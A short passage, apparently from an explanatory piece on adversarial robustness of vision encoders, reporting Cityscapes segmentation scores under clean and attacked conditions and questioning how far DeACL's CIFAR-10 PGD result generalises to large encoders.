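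The same thing happened on other tasks. The encoder scored 0.36 at labeling every region of clean street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, 0.31 under EmbedAttack and 0.03 under an attack on the finished system. According to the benchmark, this happened because the images used for training, fine-tuning and testing came from different datasets, with the possible exception of STL-10, whose pictures come from ImageNet. DeACL's own PGD accuracy of 53.95% came from a ResNet-18 trained and tested on CIFAR-10, so it is weak evidence of how well the method protects a large encoder on unfamiliar images.
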